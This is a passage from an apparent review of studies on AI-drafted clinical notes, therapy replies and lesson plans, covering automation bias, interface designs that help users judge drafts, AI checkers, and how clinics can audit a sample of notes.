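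Documentation covers several tasks, which is part of the difficulty. One therapist mostly used AI to word goals for treatment plans. If she has already chosen the goal, she can easily see whether the wording fits. Others drafted session notes from prompts as short as "therapy note, client struggling in marriage". Those six words leave out what happened in the session, so the resulting note has to be vague or include made-up details.

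Mistakes in a progress note can matter a lot because other people act on the note. Suppose a draft records that the client denied suicidal thoughts when the therapist never asked about them. The sentence is so standard that she could easily overlook it. A colleague covering for her the next week may then see less need to ask.

A mistake can also spread from one document to another. In the 30-country survey, 17.2% of respondents who used AI had used it to review or summarise earlier notes. A false statement in one note could reappear in a summary, where it would look like part of the client's established history.

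Some treatment materials are hard to check too. One of Kuang and colleagues' interviewees had ChatGPT translate a breathing exercise into Spanish. A therapist who doesn't read Spanish can't check such a translation.

Therapists who worry about AI notes are often worried about privacy. One interviewee who didn't want a system to record her sessions was concerned about how it would store the information. Privacy is a good reason to choose a tool carefully, but worrying about it won't help a therapist notice a false sentence. Inaccurate output is also a common concern, shared by 60% of the US psychologists in Petrova's report.

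Therapists may still have good reason to use AI for notes. Several who commented in the 30-country survey said it let them give clients their full attention during sessions, which could easily outweigh an occasional clumsy sentence. But using AI for documentation is low-stakes only if serious errors are rare or therapists reliably catch them.

### AI therapy notes that raters preferred

Shah and colleagues tested how good AI therapy notes are before anyone edits them. They took 50 short counselling conversations (median length about 1,000 words) from a public dataset. Therapists and several language models each wrote notes from the transcripts. Nine other therapists judged the human notes and those by two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large V2.

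The evaluators gave each note simple ratings from 1 to 5 and also applied a detailed rubric that the researchers had designed with five therapists. To measure completeness, they marked which items on a list, such as symptoms and planned follow-up, appeared in the note. For conciseness, they marked which sentences served a purpose. For faithfulness, they compared each sentence with the transcript and marked those in which the AI or therapist had made up or misinterpreted something.

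| | Therapists | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, simple rating | 2.85 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| Completeness, rubric | 29.5% | 39.7% | 38.1% |
| Conciseness, simple rating | 4.28 | 4.83 | 4.88 |
| Conciseness, rubric | 75.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Faithfulness, simple rating | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.90 |
| Faithfulness, rubric | 87.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| Overall acceptability, simple rating | 2.34 | 3.34 | 3.73 |

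On the simple scales, the AI notes scored higher than the therapists' notes on every measure, including faithfulness. But when the raters checked individual sentences, the therapists' notes were more faithful. Roughly 13% of their content failed the check, compared with about 30% of the content in the AI notes.

The rubric is the better guide because two raters who used it independently were much more likely to agree. Their agreement on faithfulness was 0.62 out of 1 with the rubric and 0.18 with the simple ratings. Shah and colleagues suspect that fluent writing made the AI notes seem more accurate than they were. A therapist who reads a draft and judges it as a whole is using a method closer to the simple rating than to the sentence check.

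The AI notes may have been less faithful partly because they were more complete. Their plan sections averaged 78.5 words, compared with 29 in the therapists' notes, and included short-term and long-term goals. If nobody mentioned a goal in the session, a note that includes it records a plan the therapist never made, even if the goal is sensible. The models also covered the client's "mental status" much more often than the therapists did, though this item includes the client's appearance, which nobody can observe from a transcript. The AI notes may have been more complete partly because the models filled in headings that the therapists had good reason to leave blank.

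The therapists' notes were far from ideal, and the AI's were more complete, so an AI draft might remind a therapist to record symptoms she would have left out. But the therapists were writing about other people's sessions from a transcript, and they may know more about their own clients than a transcript contains. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may make up less.

It is unclear whether the raters knew who had written the notes. Shah and colleagues call the test blind in their abstract but write elsewhere that the raters knew the sources. Knowing could have raised or lowered the simple ratings. It probably matters less for the sentence check, where raters had to find support in the transcript.

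Clinics can't yet replace therapists' checks of the notes with ratings from another language model. Shah and colleagues had three models score the notes' faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the scores correlated slightly negatively with the therapists' checks of individual sentences (between −0.15 and −0.22). A clinic that used these scores to choose which notes to recheck might have done worse than one that chose at random.

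### Replies that may be too comforting

In internet-based therapy, the text is part of the treatment. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026) compared replies to five invented messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that other diagnoses don't explain better. Experienced therapists wrote one reply to each message, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote another. The researchers used the model's first attempt unedited. Then 54 clinicians rated the replies from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

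The AI and the therapists received almost identical overall ratings (4.00 and 3.96). The AI scored slightly higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93), though the difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. This is an impressive result for a fairly small model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The therapists spent a median of 18 minutes on each reply, so good drafts could save them a lot of time if editing is quick.

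The clinicians' written comments were less favourable. They described the AI's replies as polished but generic, and sometimes too empathetic. Some thought the replies challenged patients too little and might reinforce avoidance. The clinicians praised the therapists' replies for being concrete and for balancing empathy with challenge.

Suppose a patient writes that she cancelled a walk because she was afraid it would make her pain worse. If her treatment depends on gradually becoming more active, a draft reply that praises her for listening to her body could encourage her to cancel the next walk too, even though it may be the reply she would most like to receive. Nothing in the draft is false, so a therapist who reviews it has to notice that it never suggests a shorter walk.

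Only 30 of the clinicians left comments, and Lamm notes that people with a complaint may be more likely to comment. That doesn't explain why their complaints differed between the two kinds of reply. The problem could be absent from the ratings because none of the five questions was about whether a reply was challenging enough.

The blinding was only partly successful, since clinicians correctly identified 63% of the AI's replies and 79% of the therapists'. They may have recognised some of the human replies by their uneven style. The therapists wrote in Danish, and their replies may have lost some polish when a translator put them into English, whereas the model wrote directly in English.

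Five messages are too few to show how often the AI would write a bad reply. The study also had no patients and no separate safety assessment. Lamm mentions automation bias as a risk of long-term use, but nobody edited the drafts, so the study couldn't test for it.

### Convincing cases without a patient

In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) used AI to write short descriptions of fictional patients for training and research on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They wanted each one to contain a particular formulation, an explanation of what keeps a person's problem going. For example, believing that the world is dangerous may lead someone to avoid stressful places.

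The researchers gave the models prompts with three levels of detail. The simplest contained basic facts such as age, occupation and type of trauma. The second level added statements about the person's experiences, and the third also specified the formulation. At the second and third levels, a model checked each case against the instructions and corrected it. Then 100 licensed clinicians rated a selection of the cases and guessed whether AI had written each one.

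| Prompt | Cases attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| Basic facts | 77.8% |
| Basic facts and experiences | 50.8% |
| Basic facts, experiences and formulation | 14.7% |

AI wrote every case, so the study did not test whether clinicians can tell AI writing from human writing. We don't know how many human-written cases the same clinicians would have attributed to AI. But the best AI cases looked human to most of them.

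The clinicians' preferences were fairly sensible, since the cases they preferred contained more of the intended structure. On a three-point scale, they rated cases with a specified formulation more than a point higher than the simplest ones. Two other raters, both doctors training in general practice, found a sense of current threat, a central part of the formulation, in 86% of the fullest cases and 19% of the simplest.

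Yet even the simplest cases generally met the diagnostic criteria for PTSD. A model can evidently write a recognisable case from very little information. If a therapist gives a chatbot only a diagnosis and a few facts, it may produce a treatment plan that suits PTSD in general but misses what keeps this client's problem going.

The clinicians could judge whether a case was plausible, but not whether it accurately described a real patient. If someone swapped two of the best cases between real patients' files, both would still be convincing, but the records would be wrong, and a reader would have to know the patients to find the mistake.

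### How to test therapists' confidence

None of these studies measured both therapists' confidence in their finished work and the quality of that work. Kuang et al. and Wang et al. asked about trust but did not rate any documents for accuracy. In the other three, clinicians judged AI text that no therapist had edited. We therefore don't know whether therapists who use AI become overconfident in their notes.

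Johnson (2026) calls on researchers to evaluate AI in mental health care task by task. This makes sense here because notes and treatment plans need different experiments.

A study of therapy notes could have 40 therapists each hold ten sessions with trained actors. Each therapist would get an AI draft of the note for five randomly chosen sessions and write the other five notes without AI. The actors' scripts would include important moments that nobody puts into words, such as tears after "I'm fine". The researchers would then know what a good note should contain, which they usually can't know with real clients.

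After finishing each note, the therapist would estimate what percentage of its sentences a reviewer would find accurate, and how many of the important moments it included. Other therapists would check the note against a video without knowing how she had written it. The researchers could then calculate separate confidence-quality gaps for accuracy and for coverage of the important moments.

If the accuracy scores varied about as much as in TN-Eval, 200 notes of each kind would be enough to detect a difference in accuracy of roughly four points, though the true number would depend on how similar each therapist's notes were to one another. The researchers should also count serious errors separately, since a note can be 98% accurate and still contain a false statement about suicide. Shah and colleagues paid $190 for each evaluation of a note. At that rate, evaluating all 400 notes twice would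 cost $152,000, and more for full-length sessions.

An experiment on whether AI improves treatment plans would need real clients, because actors can't show whether a plan works. Researchers could randomly assign therapists to plan treatment and write homework with or without AI, then track their clients' symptoms for several months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 clients in each group if clients' results were independent. Clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results, so the study would need more. Each therapist would also predict how much each client would improve. If therapists using AI predicted more improvement than the others, but their clients improved no more, the tool would have raised their confidence without improving the treatment.

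## Interface designs that help users judge a draft

Designers can have a drafting tool hide doubtful statements, mark them, or link each statement to its source. They can also change what the user does, for example by asking for her view before showing the AI's. Most experiments on these designs concern diagnosis, where the user judges one answer rather than a page of text. None of the experiments below tested teachers or therapists at their own work.

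### Withholding doubtful output

Selective prediction is one way to keep wrong suggestions from misleading people. The tool gives an answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise tells the user to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each cause needs a different treatment. The clinicians worked alone on the first three cases. For the other six, an AI scored how likely each cause was. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.

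The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld by mistake.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong prediction, and more than when they worked alone. A hospital that already shows every prediction would therefore risk little by withholding the doubtful ones, but a tool with this feature could still do harm in a hospital that uses no AI. Jabbour and colleagues compared each group with clinicians' unaided decisions but didn't compare the two groups with each other,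 so the five-point gain from withholding is less certain than the 12-point loss from showing wrong predictions.

Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean that. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, and two points higher among the 78 who had. Practice may help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

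Withholding would probably work less well in practice, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. A real tool has to estimate when it is wrong, and the language models that Omar and colleagues tested were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

An AI scribe could leave a gap in the note instead of including a doubtful statement. If clinicians read gaps as they seem to have read the missing scores, a doctor might take an empty allergy section to mean the patient has no allergies. "Allergies: not clear from the recording" would be harder to misread, but it might not prevent every misreading, since "the model defers to you" was also fairly clear.

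### Asking for the user's judgement first

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the tool and then read its analysis. Doctors in both groups could see a summary of where their answers and the AI's agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

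Blinded graders gave an average score of 85% to the doctors who saw the AI first and 82% to those who used it as a second opinion. The second group had averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

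So answering first gave no advantage. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made doctors more willing to follow it would tend to raise their scores. The main argument for answering first is that it protects people when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test this. Xu and colleagues' study gives this argument some support, because more physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its answer first.

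A second opinion can also do harm. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 second-opinion cases and fell in 12. In each of the two groups, 96–97% of doctors agreed that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. Some increase was justified, because their answers had improved on average. But the researchers asked about confidence only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether doctors also became more confident in the 12 cases where their scores fell.

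The doctors' answers influenced the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. This happened despite instructions to analyse the case independently. When the AI agrees with a doctor, it may therefore just be repeating her opinion. Designers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers.

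Asking users for their own answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Others are a delay before the AI's answer appears and a button the user must press to see it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) lists forcing functions among the designs that can help people evaluate AI advice more critically. Forcing functions have reduced overreliance in experiments, but users liked them less than simpler designs. This could be a serious problem for a drafting tool, because annoyed staff may switch to a chatbot that doesn't interrupt them.

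It is also unclear how well this approach suits drafting. A doctor can write down a diagnosis in a few seconds, but if she has to write the whole note before she sees the draft, the tool saves her no time. For the approach to be practical, she would have to write much less first.

### Explaining the answer

An explanation could help a user reject a wrong answer by showing a flaw in the reasoning. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), in an earlier trial by Jabbour's team, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

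Written explanations can make overreliance worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer. Users can evidently judge an answer better when they notice a flaw in its explanation, but a fluent explanation may have no obvious flaws.

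A newer experiment with specialists is more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought no clear improvement.

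| Format | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. It helped much more than the ranked list, but no more than a diagnosis with little explanation. Part of its advantage arose because the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, but this analysis left out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in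 a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's errors.

The result for ranked lists is the more useful warning. The researchers suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The evidence is thin, since the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in only seven cases, and in three of those the right one was further down. But a similar effect is plausible with drafts, because a note with something under every heading also looks complete.

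Step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short format, so it takes longer to read. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital would have learned little about which worked best by asking which they preferred.

This evidence applies better to some parts of a draft than others. A treatment plan rests on reasoning that a therapist can examine. A statement such as "Takes one tablet daily" reports what the patient said, so the best way to explain it is to show where in the conversation the patient said it.

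### Linking statements to their sources

The review screen that Vedadi and colleagues built at Google shows the full transcript of the consultation on the left, the editable note in the middle and the draft message to the patient on the right. This layout is meant to let a doctor check the note against what the patient said. The researchers interviewed ten outpatient doctors while designing the screen, and the doctors asked to see the original conversation, among other features.

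Vedadi and colleagues assumed that the transcript would help, but every reviewer had it, so they could not compare reviewers with and without it. The reviewers were good at correcting invented details, but they may have noticed that these looked odd without checking the transcript. Independent doctors judged that in most cases the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately, so having the transcript was not enough. The screen showed the whole transcript, and linking each sentence of the note to the relevant passage might work better.

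There is more evidence about links in answers to questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. People were also more confident in their answers when they had sources.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians answering questions about skin disease. After answering alone, the physicians saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

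| | Physician thought a passage supported the AI | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 77% | 34% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a passage supported its answer and on 66% of the others, so apparent support was a reasonable guide on average. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had initially answered correctly usually abandoned their answer. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians had trouble distinguishing passages that were only on the right subject from passages that established the answer.

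These results don't show that the links caused the mistakes, because every physician saw citations. Physicians also judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more generous. The most worrying figure is based on 23 decisions. Kim and colleagues varied whether people saw sources, so their study is better evidence of the effect of links, though not on physicians.

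A link to a source helps users judge a draft only if the linked passage is relevant to the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told three language models to cite a medical paper for every clinical claim. Even for the best model, only 15% of the cited papers were clinically relevant, though the papers were real. A doctor who checks only that a cited paper exists will be reassured without good reason.

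A link to a transcript is easier to check because the passage is short and comes from a conversation the doctor took part in, but it can still mislead. The link beside "takes one tablet daily" might lead to the moment when the doctor read out the prescription, just before the patient said she had stopped taking it. Some therapists who tried Wang and colleagues' homework summaries found hallucinations hard to imagine because the statements had links, and users who think this way have little reason to click them. Links also don't help users find omissions, because a statement missing from the note has no link.

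### Checking the draft before the user sees it

A second AI model can check a draft and flag possible errors before the user reads it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built such a checker at Stanford and described it in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025). (This is a different Chen from the one who studied oncologists' replies.) They began with a taxonomy of 59 kinds of error in five groups, such as clinical reasoning and privacy. The basic version compared each draft with the patient's message and information from the record. The improved version also retrieved up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies.

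A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and identified 102 errors. The table compares the checkers' flags with that physician's list.

| | Basic checker | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 30 (29%) | 59 (58%) |
| Errors missed | 72 | 43 |
| False alarms | 102 | 75 |
| Share of flags that were right | 23% | 44% |

Past replies roughly doubled the number of errors the checker found and reduced false alarms, probably because similar replies show what local clinicians would normally tell a patient. But more than half of the flags were still wrong by that physician's judgement. No clinician used the flags to review a draft, so we don't know whether doctors would send fewer flawed replies. In the planted-error experiment, which had no such flags, most doctors missed any given error, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

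The checker also found fewer errors in drafts that clinicians had used (0.27 per draft) than in those they had ignored (0.69), which is further evidence that clinicians can tell which drafts to ignore. A few serious problems, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. But the difference was 1.1 percentage points among 132 drafts, which amounts to one or two drafts, so it may be due to chance.

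AI checkers have particular trouble with missing content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. They tested eight checker designs, all with access to the transcript. When the error was something added or altered, the checkers scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79–94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

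The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version found 37% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on about 6% of sound notes. Another found 25%, with false alarms on about 3%, and named the missing fact. A doctor would still have to find most omissions herself. (Fox works for the company Composo.)

The number of errors a checker reports also depends on how strict it is. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the AI reviewers confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A clinic choosing a checker should therefore ask both how many errors it finds and how often it flags correct notes.

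In an experiment in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed AI summaries of medical text with and without flags. The share of important omissions identified during review rose from 50% to 79% with flags, but this counts every omission the tool flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance. They did not score the edited summaries. Flags may help people review drafts, but the evidence is preliminary.

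### Feedback on how people use the tool

Maier and colleagues gave people feedback on their own behaviour, whereas the designs described so far give users information about the AI's output. The 704 participants, all UK adults, practised fraction problems. Most had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full solutions on request. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice in the next problem.

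People who received this feedback had about half the odds of asking for full solutions, and they did better on a later test without AI. The average score was 67% with feedback alone, 62% with AI but no feedback, and 65% for people who had practised without AI. The evidence for the improvement is modest because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Giving people more points for using less help had no significant effect on either outcome.

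The feedback had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted their test scores, or on how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had checked beforehand that the assistant's solutions were correct, so the feedback addressed the loss of practice rather than the acceptance of errors.

A scribe could give similar feedback, for example by notifying a doctor that she has left the medicine list unchanged in her last 30 notes. She might then check more carefully, but like the edit rate, the message doesn't show whether the drafts were good or her review was careless. Such feedback might suit teachers better if Kirschner is right that they come to understand a lesson by planning it. A teacher who learns that the tool has chosen all her examples this term might choose some herself, which could help her even if the tool's examples were good.

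### General caution and specific warnings

Some designs make users more cautious about every draft, while others make them more cautious only about drafts that seem to have a problem. The difference matters because a user can stop being overconfident without getting better at finding errors.

The doctor in the earlier example was 92% confident in her notes when only 80% were sound. If she feels equally sure of every note, and a general reminder about AI errors lowers her confidence to 80%, she is no longer overconfident, but she still can't tell which 20 of every 100 notes are unsound. If she has time to recheck 27 of the 100, she will find about five of the unsound ones.

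Now suppose she has a checker about as good as the improved one at Stanford, whose results we treat as if they applied to whole notes. It flags 27 notes, of which 12 are unsound. If she responds sensibly to the flags, her confidence will be about 56% in the flagged notes and 89% in the rest. Her average confidence is still 80%, but she can find 12 unsound notes by rechecking the 27 flagged ones. Her AUC rises from 0.5 with the reminder to about 0.71 with the checker.

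The checker could also make her overconfident in the notes it doesn't flag, eight of which are unsound. Suppose she used to read every note and caught ten of the 20 unsound ones. If she now reads only the flagged notes and catches nine of the 12 unsound ones among them, 11 unsound notes will reach the record instead of ten.

Delays, general warnings and feedback on use encourage caution about every draft, as did the "Verify" labels in Skitka's experiment, which made no difference to errors. Automatic flags and selective prediction direct caution to likely errors, provided the tool can detect where those are. Links to sources do this only if users open them and judge the passages well. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations mostly made people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, though they should also help users find specific errors. Users who answer before seeing the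 AI's answer are led to doubt it when the two differ, so this design can't expose a mistake that the user and the AI share.

This classification is based mainly on how the designs work, because none of these experiments measured users' confidence in each finished draft. The closest evidence is from Jabbour and colleagues, whose clinicians rated the difficulty of each case from 1 to 4. On cases where the AI's prediction was wrong, the average rating was 1.20 when clinicians saw the prediction, 1.27 when the tool withheld it, and 1.17 without AI. Withholding may have made clinicians more doubtful about the cases the AI got wrong, but the difference is tiny, and any extra doubt didn't stop them from missing treatments.

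### A clinical note and a lesson plan

The draft note in the opening example lists a blood pressure tablet that the patient has stopped taking and leaves out her brother's bowel cancer. Selective prediction would help with the tablet only if the scribe assigned that statement low confidence, and it can't help with the cancer because there is no statement to withhold. A link to the right part of the transcript would expose the mistake about the tablet if the doctor opened it. An automatic check that lists the facts in the transcript might catch the missing cancer history, though the best version in Fox and colleagues' tests identified only 37% of the notes that had a missing fact.

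A short forcing function could address both errors. Before the draft opens, the doctor would type the two or three things from the visit that the note must include. If she types "stopped tablet, dizzy" and "brother, bowel cancer", she can check the draft against her own record. At 15 seconds a patient, this would take four minutes for 16 patients, a quarter of the average time that scribes saved in Rotenstein and colleagues' study. It works only if she remembers the remark about the brother, but she is more likely to remember it straight after the visit than at the end of the day. Everett and colleagues' trial is weak evidence on whether this would work, because their doctors had the whole case in writing and didn't need to remember anything.

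The screen could also highlight the parts of the conversation that the note leaves out, rather than showing where each sentence in the note came from. The brother's cancer would then stand out in the transcript, but so would small talk about parking. None of the experiments here tested this design.

Suppose a teacher asks for a lesson on comparing fractions for nine-year-olds. The draft includes the rule that the larger fraction is the one with fewer pieces missing from the whole. This works for 3/4 and 2/4 but not for 1/2 and 6/8, because 6/8 is larger even though it is missing two pieces and 1/2 is missing one. The draft also relies on long word problems, and the teacher forgot to mention that half the class reads poorly.

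An automatic checker might find the false rule, but only if it tries the rule on new examples. If it only solves the problems on the worksheet, and the rule happens to work for all of them, it will miss the error. Step-by-step reasoning could make the false rule more convincing to a teacher who isn't confident in mathematics, since fluent explanations misled the non-experts in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A link to the curriculum would confirm that pupils of this age should compare fractions, but not that the rule is right.

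None of these features would reveal that the word problems are too hard to read, because that information isn't in the draft or in anything the tool has been given. Before writing anything, the tool could ask the teacher which pupils are likely to struggle and why. Her answer would provide information the tool needs and give her something to check the plan against. Everett and colleagues found that a diagnostic AI became less independent when it was given the doctor's view first. For a lesson plan, the teacher's influence is mostly welcome, because she has information about her class that the tool lacks. But if she wrongly believes that her pupils understand what a denominator is, the plan will probably make the same assumption.

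## Checks by clinics and schools: audits, training and rules

Individual doctors and teachers see only their own AI drafts, so even with a good review screen they can't easily tell whether an error was a one-off. A hospital or school can compare hundreds of drafts and check a sample of the finished work.

### What shows up across many drafts

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found a clear pattern in the errors. In 22 consultations, one scribe left out a working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient, and this happened with both note templates they tried. A doctor who noticed this once would probably just add the diagnosis, but a hospital that saw it 22 times could ask the vendor to fix the template. The other two scribes sometimes described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls, where none was possible.

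An organisation can also check whether a tool works less well for some patients. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research in which speech-recognition error rates were twice as high for Black speakers. A doctor with few Black patients is unlikely to see this difference in her own notes.

Collecting users' comments takes less work than checking notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses 428 comments from 279 physicians. Some physicians found that notes needed little editing, while others described extensive editing as a burden. A hospital could look into why their experiences differ, but the comments cover only the problems that physicians noticed.

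Organisations can check only the AI tools they know about. In Pungitore and Mosier's small survey, 43 of the 44 respondents did work with AI tools that their institution did not provide.

### How to audit a sample of notes

A clinic could audit its notes in six steps:

1. Choose signed notes at random, with enough from telephone visits, interpreted visits and other situations where the tool may do worse.
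2. Save the recording, the draft and the signed note for each visit.
3. Ask a clinician who didn't write the note to listen to the recording and list the important facts before she reads either version.
4. Have her compare both versions with her list, without knowing which is the draft, and grade each error by the harm it could cause. The UC Davis form has a suitable scale. A second clinician should check some of the same notes.
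5. Count the serious errors that the doctor removed, left in and added.
6. Show each doctor what the reviewers found in her notes, and correct the patient's record where necessary.

Privacy rules sensibly limit how long recordings are kept, so a clinic that wants to check notes against them has to choose its sample early. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to the use of AI scribes. Guidance in Manitoba, Canada, tells adopters to set retention to 30 days, and NHS Scotland wants session data deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it.

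*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* recommends auditing transcripts but warns that clinicians don't say all their reasoning aloud. If a signed note contains a conclusion that isn't in the transcript, reviewers should therefore ask the clinician about it before treating it as an error. Visits with an interpreter need a reviewer who speaks both languages. In the simulated visits described in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. A reviewer who followed only the English half of the conversation would have thought most of those notes were accurate.

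Suppose a clinic audits 300 notes and finds one serious error in each of 16 drafts. The doctors removed eight of these errors, left eight in and added two of their own, so ten signed notes, or 3.3%, have a serious error. The true rate is probably between 2% and 6%, which is precise enough to be useful. The share of draft errors that the doctors catch is much less certain, because with only 16 errors to catch, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

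As with automatic checkers, an audit's result depends on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues applied different standards to a sample of their notes, the share with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. A clinic should therefore write down what counts as an error and use the same definition in every audit. Otherwise it may conclude that the scribe has got worse when the reviewers have only become stricter.

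Reviewers may also agree too readily when software flags an error. Fox and colleagues had two clinicians check samples of suspected errors, and the clinicians judged 29 of 30 and 16 of 16 to be genuine, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the flags were right or whether clinicians tend to agree with flags. A clinic could find out by mixing statements it knows are correct into the flagged ones.

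Audits take a lot of time. If each rating takes ten minutes, as with the PDSQI-9, two reviewers who each rate the same 300 notes would need 100 hours in total, and listening to the recordings would add many more. To save effort, *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes checking transcripts first where speech-recognition models disagree. This could help a clinic find errors, but those transcripts are the difficult ones, so they wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the clinic's overall error rate.

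Because schools have no recording to check a lesson plan against, a colleague could work through a sample of worksheets without the answer sheet and then look at what pupils wrote on them. Reading a whole term's worksheets together would also show whether they have become monotonous.

The developer of a teaching tool can check far more material than a school can. Oak National Academy describes using language models to evaluate lessons from its teaching tool, Aila, against its teaching rubric, and using teachers' feedback to bring those evaluations closer to its standards. But a developer doesn't know the class, so its checks can't replace the school's.

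### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Edit rates are a reasonable way to decide whose notes to audit first, but they can't replace the audit. Hospitals will be tempted to use them that way because they are easy to calculate for every note. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (2026), Bala, who analyses medical billing, recommends tracking how many notes go out unedited and treating a physician who stops editing as a warning sign. But Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) that minimal editing may reflect either an accurate model or too little scrutiny.

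A hospital can interpret the edit rate better if it also knows how many errors are in the signed notes.

| | Few serious errors in signed notes | Many serious errors in signed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Low edit rate | The drafts are probably good | The doctor is probably missing errors |
| High edit rate | The doctor is fixing poor drafts or rewriting good ones | The doctor's edits miss the serious errors or add new ones |

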